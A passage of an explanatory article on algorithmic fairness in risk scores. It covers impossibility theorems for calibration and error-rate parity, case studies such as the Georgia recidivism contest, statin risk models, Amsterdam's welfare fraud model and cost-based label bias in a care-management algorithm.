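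The first row is worse than the others by any reasonable standard, because the hospital gives most of the places to the group with lower risks and finds the fewest complications. Choosing among the other three is harder. Matching places to complications, as Petersen and colleagues suggest, gives A's patients some chance of a place but reaches 21 fewer patients than the corrected ranking does. The lottery gives a patient who will have a complication the same 44% chance of a place in either group, but reaches even fewer patients. Statistics can show how many fewer patients each option reaches, but whether that is acceptable depends on what the monitoring is for and who else might care for the patients left out.

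Petersen and colleagues use a measure they call expected under-representation to check whether a model selects too few people from a group. At each threshold, they divide the group's share of the people selected by its share of the events, counting any result above 1 as 1. They then average the results over the thresholds. A value of 1 means that the group's share of the people selected is never below its share of the events.

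One study compared AUCs across groups for a model that predicts diagnoses of major depression from demographic information in a national health registry. The model was well calibrated overall, but its AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.75 between groups. In groups with lower AUCs, the model had less information to tell people apart, so it gave fewer people very high or very low scores. When places in care are scarce and go to the people with the highest scores, these groups tend to get too few places, even if the average score is right in every group.

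Petersen and colleagues suggest that developers could report both a risk score and a separate suggested ranking. Doctors would still see an unadjusted estimate of each patient's risk, and the people running the programme could adjust the ranking to meet their chosen standard of fairness.

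## Can a model pass every test at once?

Accurate scores can leave a gap between the two cross-group AUCs, as the hospital's corrected scores did. Careful modelling can't remove such conflicts. Chouldechova and a second team separately proved that some fairness criteria cannot all hold at once when groups have different base rates.

### Predictive value and error rates

Chouldechova's result needs only the four cells of the confusion matrix. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The model flags N × p × TPR people who have the event and N × (1 − p) × FPR people who do not. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds that a flagged person has the event:

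PPV / (1 − PPV) = p / (1 − p) × TPR / FPR,

where PPV is the positive predictive value. Solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's equation:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same true positive rate, only the base rate on the right side of the equation can still differ, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. Suppose the hospital wants to find 80% of complications in each group and wants half of the flagged patients in each group to have complications. The false positive rate would have to be 0.20 in B and 0.09 in A, but the model's actual rate is 0.20 in both.

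The equation also shows how much of the COMPAS gap was unavoidable. If the tool had caught 72% of white reoffenders with a predictive value of 63%, as it did for Black defendants, its false positive rate would still have been 27% for white defendants and 45% for Black defendants.

The one exception is a model that never flags anyone without the event, which few real models come close to achieving. Such a model has a predictive value of 100% in every group, and it can miss the same share of events in each.

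Chouldechova also warns that calibrated scores can fail predictive parity, as the hospital's corrected scores do.

### Average scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone applies a threshold. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
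- People who have the event get the same average score in each group.
- People who do not have the event get the same average score in each group.

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the model predicts perfectly. The proof is short. Let y be the average score of people with the event and x the average score of people without it. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to its number of events, so

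(1 − p)x + py = p, or x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p).

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side of the second equation is the same too, so the base rates must be equal. The exception is perfect prediction, where x = 0 and y = 1. In that case the second equation divides zero by zero, and the first holds for any base rate.

The hospital can meet the first condition or the other two:

| Average score | Group A | Group B |
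|---|---|---|
| Original scores, patients with a complication | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| Original scores, patients without one | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Corrected scores, patients with a complication | 25.2% | 41.2% |
| Corrected scores, patients without one | 8.3% | 14.7% |

The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so it also covers a doctor's estimates. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but don't guarantee it. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can nearly meet all three only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. This leaves open how large the gaps must be in ordinary cases.

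### An accounting identity

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, answer this with an equation. It applies to any score that is calibrated for the whole population, even if it is wrong within groups. For the hospital, the terms are:

- Imbalance is B's average score minus A's, among patients with the same outcome.
- Miscalibration is B's event rate minus A's, among patients with the same score.
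- The weight on each difference is the share of all patients who have that outcome or score, times A's share of those patients, times B's share of them.

The identity is then

weighted imbalance + weighted miscalibration = mean squared error × (B's share of patients with the event − B's share of patients without it).

Mean squared error is the Brier score from the previous section. B has 200 of the 300 patients with a complication and 800 of the 1,700 without one, so the difference in shares is 0.667 − 0.471 = 0.196.

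| | Original scores | Scores corrected within each group |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.0991 | 0.0962 |
| Total (error × 0.196) | 0.0194 | 0.0189 |
| Miscalibration | 0.0194 | 0 |
| Imbalance, patients with a complication | 0 | 0.0053 |
| Imbalance, patients without one | 0 | 0.0135 |

(The last two entries in the right-hand column add up to 0.0189 before rounding.) The correction turned all of the miscalibration into imbalance, and the total fell slightly because the corrected scores are a little more accurate.

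The proof splits one covariance twice. In the example, this is the covariance between having a complication and belonging to B, which is 0.025. The part that remains among patients with the same score is the miscalibration, and the rest is the association between score and group. The part of that association that remains among patients with the same outcome is the imbalance. The miscalibration and the imbalance add up to the original covariance times (1 − d), where d is the difference in average score between patients with and without a complication. For the original scores, d is 0.339 − 0.117 = 0.223 before rounding, so the sum is 0.025 × 0.777 = 0.0194.

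Elzayn and Goldin call the total the "total unfairness budget" and conclude that accuracy and fairness go together, because a more accurate score has a smaller budget. But a small budget can hide large gaps, because its terms can be positive or negative, and a gap against one group can cancel a gap against the other. Suppose both groups had a base rate of 20%, and a model had a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.10 in A, but 0.70 and 0.30 in B. A flag would mean a 69% risk in A and a 37% risk in B. The model would be worse for B on all of these measures, yet the budget would be zero because the groups have the same base rate. Elzayn and Goldin say that the identity describes such offsets and does not justify them. An auditor should therefore report each term separately, and a developer can't assume that a more accurate model has smaller gaps.

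They tested the identity on four standard datasets: COMPAS, census incomes, German credit records and a Portuguese bank's marketing calls. They trained four types of model, starting with one input and adding more, and recalibrated each model for the whole population. The measured total closely followed the predicted one as the error fell. The two had to match, apart from estimation error, because the identity follows from algebra.

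In their second, more informative experiment, the researchers applied nine methods from two widely used fairness libraries to the same datasets. Methods that reduced imbalance tended to increase miscalibration, and vice versa. They also tended to reduce accuracy, which increased the total. The researchers then penalised a model only for imbalance among people with the event. In some datasets, this also reduced the imbalance among people without it. In COMPAS, it reversed the direction of the imbalance among people who were not rearrested.

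The conflict is weaker when the outcome is a quantity, such as the cost of care. Elzayn and Goldin construct a case in which an imperfect prediction is calibrated and balanced even though the groups have different average outcomes. The groups in this case differ only in how many people fall in the upper and lower halves of the outcome range, and have the same distribution of outcomes within each half. Real data are unlikely to meet this condition.

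### Coming close

Few auditors insist on exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) examined how often a model could have approximately equal false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values across groups. They divided each rate into steps of one percentage point and counted the combinations that satisfy Chouldechova's equation. They found 3,640 combinations when the groups' rates had to match exactly, all with equal base rates, and 199,314 when the rates could differ by up to 10 points. When the rates could differ by up to 5 points, there were many solutions for base rates up to 10 points apart, and in some cases up to 20.

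They then looked for solutions in five real datasets, with 32 combinations of outcome and grouping. For each combination, they checked whether a list of any length, in which 30% of the people were false positives, would approximately meet all three criteria. They found such a list for all but three combinations.

Chouldechova's equation depends on the odds in each group, which explains why the percentage-point gap between base rates did not decide which cases failed. In a Ukrainian school examination in German, the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones, the odds differed by a factor of 3.9, and no list worked. In US data on commuting times, the base rates for racial groups ranged from 49% to 69%, a slightly wider gap, but the odds differed by a factor of only 2.4, and lists covering anything from 5% to 55% of people worked.

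These results are less encouraging than they look, because Bell and colleagues chose the lists with the outcomes already known. They proved that suitable lists exist, but not that a model could find them from the inputs, and they acknowledge that finding such a model is an open problem.

A tolerance in percentage points can also hide a large relative difference. Suppose the hospital had a better model, with a true positive rate of 0.80 in both groups and false positive rates of 0.05 in A and 0.10 in B. Its predictive values would be 64% and 67%, so it would pass all three tests at a tolerance of 5 points. But among patients who were not going to have a complication, those in B would be twice as likely as those in A to get a false alarm.

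### Giving up one condition

Another approach is to keep calibration exact and drop one of the balance conditions. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) studies how the two kinds of error trade off when scores stay calibrated within each group.

The running example shows how much harm this can do. With corrected scores, the average score among patients who have a complication is 41.2% in B and 25.2% in A. If the hospital has no better data for A, it can close this gap only by making B's scores less informative. It could pick 76% of B's patients at random and give them all B's base rate of 20% as their score. The scores would still be calibrated, and the averages for patients with a complication would match. But the gap for patients without one would grow from 6.4 to 10.4 percentage points, and the total in the accounting identity would rise from 0.0189 to 0.0220.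 The hospital would lose its individual risk estimates for about three quarters of B's patients, without helping anyone in A.

Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, found a compromise that gives up less. They require the scores to be calibrated, but they require equal error rates only for the decisions based on those scores. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns average scores, while a decision depends only on whether a score is above or below the threshold.

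The hospital's corrected scores already pass every test at once, because a threshold of 20% flags the same patients as before, which keeps the error rates equal.

This works only if, in every group, the flagged people have an average risk at or above the threshold and the others have an average risk below it. In the hospital, the flagged patients' average risks are 31% and 50%, and the others' are 3% and 6%, so any threshold between about 6% and 31% works. The 40% threshold for the risky operation doesn't, because the flagged patients in A have an average risk of only 31%. To keep error rates equal at that threshold, the model's true positive rate would have to be at least six times its false positive rate, and it is now only four times as high. More informative data can raise that ratio enough to remove a conflict that looked unavoidable.

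When the scores don't already fit, Reich and Vijaykumar adjust them as little as possible, partly at random. On the COMPAS data, this removed the racial gap in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. They also simulated a lender, using a US household survey with more than 1,800 variables. The predicted outcome was being able to pay rent, mortgage and utility bills, so the true positive rate is the share of reliable payers who would get a loan.

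| | Lender's loss | TPR, more / less educated | FPR, more / less educated | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate scores | 0.517 | 0.795 / 0.661 | 0.341 / 0.255 | 0.072 |
| Calibrated scores with equal TPR | 0.532 | 0.727 / 0.727 | 0.299 / 0.339 | 0.073 |
| Sensitive inputs left out | 0.591 | 0.603 / 0.518 | 0.202 / 0.230 | 0.077 |

Equalizing true positive rates raised the lender's loss by 3%, and keeping the scores calibrated as well did not raise it further. Fewer of the reliable payers with more education would get loans. Leaving out sensitive inputs, a common precaution, was worse for the lender and for reliable payers in both groups. Chouldechova's equation still applies to the compromise, and Reich and Vijaykumar note that predictive values stay unequal.

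### Why no checklist can certify fairness

A model that meets every criterion on an auditor's list could still fail one that the auditor had not thought of. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that, for any finite list, there is always such a criterion if the groups' data differ at all. They treat a criterion as a comparison of group averages, such as the average score or the share of people flagged. Unlike the earlier theorems, this one applies even when base rates are equal.

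Suppose the only check is that both groups have the same average score. A model could pass by giving half of A a score of 10%, the other half 30%, and everyone in B 20%. A threshold of 25% would then flag half of A and nobody in B. Adding a check at that threshold would still leave the same problem possible at others. A list of m checks, plus the rule that a group's shares must add up to one, gives m + 1 equations. If people are divided into m + 2 types, there are more shares than equations, so it is always possible to change a group's make-up without changing the result of any check.

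The theorem's standard is very demanding because any difference between the groups' data counts as a potential violation, even one unrelated to the decision. Matsui Smola and Smola accept that whether a difference matters depends on the application. A finite list of tests can also be enough to answer a narrower question. For example, the hospital's original model has only two scores, so equal true and false positive rates prove that patients with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores in both groups.

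Calibration within groups amounts to an infinite list of criteria, one for every function of the score, but it doesn't guarantee fairness. The criteria depend only on the score and the outcome, so two groups can match on all of them and still differ in their inputs.

Well-chosen criteria do limit what can go undetected. Matsui Smola and Smola rank the possible criteria by how much they vary across the pooled data and show that the best m to check are the m that vary most. The largest difference that can then remain is at most

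2 × √λ,

where λ is the variance of the next criterion on the ranking, the first one left unchecked. If these variances fall in proportion to 1/m², doubling the number of checks halves the worst case. It never reaches zero as long as some variation is left unchecked.

They also measured how much of the actual difference remained in three datasets. Reducing the squared difference to 10% of its original size took 2 criteria for COMPAS, 12 for a census dataset comparing men's and women's incomes, and 30 for Californian census data comparing white and non-white people. A tenth of the squared difference is still about a third of the difference itself. These criteria are mathematical combinations of all the inputs, so an auditor can't use these numbers to work out how many familiar fairness metrics would be enough.

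The choice of checks mattered as much as their number. The researchers needed 34 comparisons of the averages of ordinary inputs in the income data when they followed the column order, but only 4 when they started with the largest differences.

Calibration and ranking checks therefore make an audit more informative. A model that passes them as well as the error-rate checks has no large gap of the kinds they measure, but this doesn't prove that the model is fair. The theorem is not a reason to use fewer checks, because an audit of error rates alone rules out fewer kinds of gap.

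### Meeting criteria and reporting them

When base rates differ, some combinations of criteria are impossible for any useful model, while others depend on the data or cause no conflict at all:

| Criteria | Can a model meet them together? |
|---|---|
| Equal true and false positive rates, and equal predictive values | Only if it makes no false positives |
| Calibration within groups, and equal average scores for people with the same outcome | Only if it predicts perfectly |
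| Calibration within groups, and equal true and false positive rates at one threshold | Sometimes, depending on the threshold and the model's accuracy |
| Calibration within groups, and equal within-group AUCs | Yes, as the hospital's corrected scores do |

These limits mean that developers have to decide which gaps to accept. An auditor can still measure every gap, because error rates, predictive values, calibration curves and AUCs come from the same records of scores, groups and outcomes. For the corrected scores, the auditor could report accurate calibration and equal error rates alongside the gaps in predictive value and cross-group AUC. The hospital's most accurate scores would fail a rule that required every gap to be zero.

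## What happens when a model is adjusted to equalise one metric?

Developers can equalise almost any single metric across groups, but the methods differ in how they affect the scores. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* groups these methods by when developers intervene. They can reweight the data before training, penalise unequal error rates during training, or change the decision thresholds afterwards.

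### Separate thresholds and lotteries

Changing the thresholds is the simplest method, because it needs only each person's score and group. Hardt and colleagues showed that separate thresholds can equalise true positive rates, while equalized odds may also need randomisation. A hospital that chooses at random between two thresholds can reach any point on the straight line between their points on a group's ROC curve. Equalized odds needs a single point that both groups can reach, so the group with the lower curve at that point sets the limit.

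Take the hospital whose scores of 5% and 30% were exactly right, but whose true positive rates were 0.60 in group A and 0.86 in group B. With only two scores, it needs a lottery even to equalise the true positive rates. These are its options:

| Rule | Flagged in A | Flagged in B | TPR, A / B | FPR, A / B | Complications among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 20% | 200 | 500 | 0.60 / 0.86 | 0.16 / 0.42 | 210 |
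| Equal TPR, by flagging more of A | 714 | 500 | 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.70 / 0.42 | 236 |
| Equal TPR, by flagging fewer of B | 200 | 350 | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.16 / 0.30 | 165 |
| Equalized odds | 375 | 401 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.34 / 0.34 | 189 |

Flagging 514 low-risk patients in A finds only 26 more complications. It also reverses the gap in false positive rates, which stays at 27 points.

Flagging fewer patients in B takes monitoring away from 150 patients with a 30% risk, 45 of whom go on to have a complication, and nobody in A benefits. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means making groups equal by making the better-served one worse off.

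To equalize odds, the hospital monitors 175 low-risk patients in group A, chosen by lot, and leaves out 99 high-risk patients in group B. Compared with using a single threshold, it monitors 76 more people and finds 21 fewer complications.

None of these rules changes a score, so calibration and AUC stay the same. An auditor who looked only at the scores would miss the harm of giving monitoring to people with a 5% risk and refusing it to people with a 30% risk. Calibration gets worse only if the developer builds the adjustment into the scores, for instance by subtracting points from everyone in B so that one threshold gives the desired result. That would also move B's patients down the combined ranking, as the software error did.

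### Levelling down with calibrated scores

A developer who wants to keep the scores calibrated has even fewer options. The equation in Kleinberg and colleagues' proof means that the two kinds of error rise and fall together within a group, so the developer can't lower one by accepting more of the other. The hospital could close one gap by giving randomly chosen patients in B the group's base rate as their score. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated method does better than this crude one if the original scores are already as good as the data allow. They don't recommend it, though, and write that most practitioners would object to withholding predictions at random. They add that it may be wiser to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a weakened version of both.

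### Penalties and reweighted data

The other methods change the scores themselves. Ordinary training looks for the scores with the smallest prediction error. With a fairness penalty, the developer instead minimises

prediction error + λ × gap between groups,

where λ sets how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. The algorithm may find better ways to tell people apart in the badly served group, if the data contain any. Otherwise it can shrink the gap by pulling everybody's scores towards the middle, which damages calibration.

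Reweighting makes some people count for more than others in training. Suppose the hospital's developer halves the weight of patients in B who had complications. If the inputs reveal who belongs to B, the model learns odds half as large for that group, so a 30% risk becomes 18% and a 5% risk becomes 2.6%. At a threshold of 20%, the hospital would no longer flag anyone in B. B's AUC would stay the same, but its calibration curve would show that the predicted risks were too low.

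### The recidivism forecasting contest

In 2021, the US National Institute of Justice ran a contest to predict which people on parole in Georgia would reoffend. Most categories used the Brier score alone. The fairness categories used

(1 − Brier score) × (1 − |FPR for Black people − FPR for white people|),

and treated any score of 50% or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

Mohler and Porter (2021), in *A note on the multiplicative fairness score*, tried 11 versions of a model on the contest's data. These covered 18,028 people released between 2013 and 2015, of whom 29.8% reoffended within a year. They trained each version on 9,000 people and tested it on the rest. Six of the results were:

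| Method | Brier score | FPR, Black | FPR, white | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.192 | 6.7% | 4.2% | 0.787 |
| Linear regression | 0.192 | 4.8% | 3.0% | 0.793 |
| Linear regression with a fairness penalty | 0.193 | 4.3% | 2.6% | 0.794 |
| Gradient boosting (many small decision trees) | 0.192 | 4.5% | 3.0% | 0.796 |
| Linear regression, Black people's high scores lowered | 0.192 | 3.4% | 3.0% | 0.804 |
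| Linear regression, all scores capped | 0.192 | 0% | 0% | 0.808 |

Capping replaces every score of 50% or more with 49.99%. The model then predicts that nobody will reoffend, so it makes no false positives in either group and the gap disappears.

Capping the scores barely reduces accuracy. The cutoff is far above the base rate, so few people have scores high enough to cap, and the Brier score changes little for those who do. If a person's true risk is 60%, the expected squared error is 0.24 with the correct score and 0.25 with the capped one. By contrast, the 1.8-point gap in false positive rates lowers linear regression's overall score by 0.015. To gain as much through better prediction, a team would have had to lower its Brier score from 0.192 to about 0.177, and none of the 11 versions got below 0.192. Even a team that gave everybody the base rate of 29.8% would have had an overall score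 of about 0.791, higher than logistic regression's.

The capped model also satisfies equalized odds exactly, because its true positive rate is zero in both groups. Hardt and colleagues had noted that any constant prediction satisfies equalized odds. Calibration and ranking checks could both detect the cap. If the original scores were right, people with a capped score reoffend more often than the score implies, and the people at highest risk all have the same score. Mohler and Porter point out that such scores are useless in practice, since parole services need to find the people who most need support.

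The result depends partly on the cutoff. At a 70% cutoff, nearly every method scored 0.808, because almost nobody's score was that high. At 30%, close to the base rate, linear regression had false positive rates of 48.5% and 35.4% and scored only 0.702, while no method scored higher than capping, at 0.798.

Mohler and Porter entered the contest themselves. They capped the women's scores but not the men's, and placed first, third and second in the three fairness rounds for women. They didn't reach the top five in any fairness round for men.

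### Heart risk and statins

A parity rule can do more damage when doctors act on the scores. Under US guidelines at the time, a ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke above 7.5% was a reason to consider a statin, and one above 20% a reason for intensive treatment. Stanford HAI's *Ensuring the Fairness of Algorithms that Predict Patient Disease Risk* (2022) describes a study by Agata Foryciarz and colleagues that compared two ways of making such scores fairer. The study used data on more than 25,000 people aged 40 to 79, divided into Black women, white women, Black men and white men. One model used group recalibration, which adjusts each group's scores to match its observed event rates. The other had a penalty for unequal error rates at both thresholds.

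The penalty brought error rates closer together and hardly affected ranking, with an AUC of 0.822 compared with 0.827 for an unadjusted model. But it made some scores too high and others too low. People with a score of 7.5% had an actual risk of about 4%, and people with a score of 20% had an actual risk of about 44%. Doctors who followed the guidelines would have given statins to some people who didn't need them and too little treatment to others at high risk. An auditor who compared only AUCs would have missed this problem almost entirely.

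After group recalibration, scores of 7.5% nearly matched actual risk, but the gaps in false negative rates grew. Recalibration worked less well at scores of 20%, where the actual risk for Black men was about 17% before it and 27% after, with a wide margin of error. The researchers had only about 2,500 people for recalibrating all four groups, and few had high scores.

Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, tested more methods on far more people. They used insurance records for 5.8 million Americans aged 40 to 75 with no history of cardiovascular disease or statins. The estimated ten-year event rate ranged from 8.3% for Asian patients to 13.6% for Black patients. The researchers compared ordinary training on everyone with several alternatives:

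- a separate model for each group
- penalties for gaps in AUC or prediction error
- training that concentrates on the worst-served group
- penalties for violating equalized odds

They judged each model by net benefit, as Khor and colleagues did, and assumed that statins cut everybody's risk by 27.5%.

Ordinary training usually gave the highest AUC for every group. A few alternatives had slightly more net benefit for some groups, because their scores were better calibrated near the threshold. Once the researchers moved each threshold to correct for miscalibration, no alternative beat ordinary training for any group.

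A weak equalized odds penalty did little harm, and it improved the calibration of the ordinary model, which had overestimated risk somewhat. A strong penalty closed the gaps in error rates but pulled the scores towards the average risk, so they were too high for low-risk patients and too low for high-risk ones. Net benefit fell in every racial and ethnic group, including those with the lowest true positive rates before the adjustment.

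Most of that loss came from miscalibration rather than worse ranking. Doctors could recover much of it by adjusting their thresholds to correct for the miscalibration, but the penalty then no longer equalised the error rates, which differed between groups about as much as under ordinary training, or more.

Pfohl and colleagues assume that the records are equally accurate for every group and that a clinic can treat everyone above the threshold. They also lacked full ten-year follow-up for about 82% of patients, who died, started a statin or left the insurer before then without a recorded event. To compensate, they gave extra weight to similar patients whose outcomes were known. This works only if the records capture whatever links dropping out to heart risk.

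Later studies in other fields mostly had similar results. They include Elzayn and Goldin's tests of fairness methods and Yang and colleagues' comparison of chest X-ray models, though neither repeated the statin experiment. Reich and Vijaykumar's earlier lending simulation is a partial exception, because the lender lost little by equalising true positive rates.

### Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

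Amsterdam tried to equalise a metric in Smart Check, a model it built to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation and later used to screen real people. The model used 15 inputs, which did not include gender or nationality. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the code and results, which the city released to a joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

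The city chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. This differs from the false positive rate, which counts only people whose applications didn't need investigating. The choice reflected what a flag could lead to. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and the city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Its original model did not:

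| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

As with COMPAS, the group with the higher false positive rate had the more reliable flags.

The developers retrained the model on reweighted data. Among applications that had needed investigation, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. They did the reverse for the remaining applications. Non-Western applicants had been almost twice as likely as Western ones to be wrongly flagged, and retraining nearly removed this gap. But the difference in the share of wrong flags between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew. The disadvantage of full-time parents, a group the city had not checked, also grew.

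When base rates differ, Chouldechova's equation rules out equality on every measure at once, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports overstates this when it calls trade-offs between measures mathematically guaranteed.

The city wrote in *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's public notice about the tool, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. In 2023, it then ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The adjusted model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants, which was the reverse of the original model's bias. It also flagged more people than the city had hoped, and was no better than caseworkers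 at finding applications that needed investigation. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023.

The training data may explain part of the failure. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people on welfare. Scores learned from such data are likely to be too high for ordinary applicants, and Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low. Comparing predicted with observed rates on recent applications might have revealed the problem before the pilot.

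The reversal between groups is harder to explain. The pilot was small and Lighthouse Reports gives no margins of error, so chance may have played a part. The developers had also tuned the weights to old cases, and nothing ensured that the balance would hold for new applicants.

Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers. The city's own analysis found that they also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the reporters that going back to caseworkers was itself a decision to use a biased process. Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, would rather address the causes of discrimination than optimise a model afterwards, and suggests it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

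### When equal error rates are worth the cost

Amsterdam's aim was still reasonable. An applicant who has done nothing wrong gains nothing from an investigation, however accurate the score behind it. If one group faces more of these investigations, a city can decide to spread them more evenly and accept that it will miss some faulty applications. Levelling down also has a different effect here, because flagging fewer people in an over-investigated group spares some of them a needless investigation, whereas patients in B lose care when a hospital flags fewer of them.

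Hardt and colleagues also argue that equalising error rates gives decision makers an incentive to improve their predictions. If a lender predicts repayment poorly for one group, a single threshold can deny loans to reliable borrowers in that group. A duty to equalise error rates shifts the cost of poor prediction to the lender, who can reduce it by collecting better data. This works only if the decision maker bears the loss. In the hospital example, patients would suffer the 21 complications missed under equalized odds, so the managers would feel much less pressure to improve the model.

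Biased records are another reason to look at error rates. Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 1,000 people, of whom 200 reoffend. In each group, a tool flags 160 of the 200 who reoffend and 160 of the 800 who don't, so it treats the groups identically. But in group B, the police also wrongly record 100 of those 800 as reoffending, 20 of whom the tool had flagged.

| According to the records | Group A | Group B |
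|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 160/800 = 0.20 | 140/700 = 0.20 |
| True positive rate | 160/200 = 0.80 | 180/300 = 0.60 |
| Predictive value | 160/320 = 50% | 180/320 = 56% |

An auditor who trusted the predictive values would conclude that the tool underrates B's risk, and a developer who recalibrated it to the records would raise B's scores. A developer who adjusted the tool to satisfy equal opportunity would also flag more of B. Only an auditor who relied on the false positive rates would correctly conclude that the tool needs no change.

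That depends on how the mistakes arise. In this example, the police are equally likely to make a false record whether or not the tool has flagged the person. If the police watched flagged people more closely, the false positive rates would be misleading too. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend finding out where the errors in the records come from and checking calibration against an outcome that doesn't have the same errors.

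## Can a model pass calibration and ranking checks and still be unfair?

A calibration check compares scores with recorded outcomes, so a model can pass it and still be unfair if the records measure the wrong thing. Label bias occurs when the recorded outcome (the label) systematically misrepresents what it is meant to measure, in ways that differ between groups. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments.

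### Predicting cost instead of illness

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access to the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective as well as patients' later health records, a combination auditors rarely get. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Each year the algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to score patients. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

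The programme was meant for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted their medical costs. The researchers therefore ran the same check on two outcomes. A score is unbiased for an outcome Y if

E[Y | score, Black] = E[Y | score, white],

where E is the average. The algorithm came close to passing when Y was cost and failed when Y was illness:

| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
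|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

A count of diagnoses depends partly on how often a patient sees a doctor, so the researchers also looked at test results. At the same score, Black patients had worse results for blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol.

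Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understates how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference in cost, including poor transport, the demands of work and childcare, lower trust in the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

Another metric based on cost would not have exposed the problem. A sick patient who receives little care has low costs, so a low score counts as correct whether the auditor calculates a true positive rate, a calibration curve or an AUC.

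To estimate how the gap in health affected the programme, the researchers simulated selection without it. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model probably couldn't achieve that increase, because the simulation used illness that the hospital knew about only afterwards and never brought in the very sick white patients who were also below the threshold.

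A second experiment gives a more realistic estimate. The researchers trained three new models on the same inputs, each with a different label, and looked at the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores:

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
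| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so a developer could have defended any of the labels. But changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-scoring group.

Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose enrollees at random from patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

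The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined health with cost, without changing the inputs or training method. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Checking a second outcome helps only if that outcome doesn't share the first one's errors. Paulus and Kent give the example of a model that directs cancer screening to groups with high rates of diagnosed cancer. Doctors find more thyroid and breast cancers in affluent communities because they look for them more often. The model would send still more screening there, and the new diagnoses would make its predictions appear correct.

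### One score for everyone in a group

A model can also be calibrated on a good label and still give almost no information about individuals. Suppose the hospital in the running example scores every patient at their group's base rate, which is 10% in group A and 20% in group B. The model is perfectly calibrated because each score matches the event rate among the patients who receive it. But all the patients in a group tie, so the AUC within each group is 0.50.

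If the hospital monitors everyone with a score of at least 15%, it will monitor everyone in B and nobody in A, so it will miss all 100 of A's complications. With the corrected scores of 31% and 3% for A, it would catch 80 of them at the same threshold.

An auditor who only compares AUCs between groups will find no gap, because both are 0.50, and must notice that 0.50 is low to detect the problem. The comparison does reveal the problem if the developer withholds information about only one group. If B keeps its corrected scores, its AUC is 0.80 and A's is 0.50, although both groups are still perfectly calibrated.

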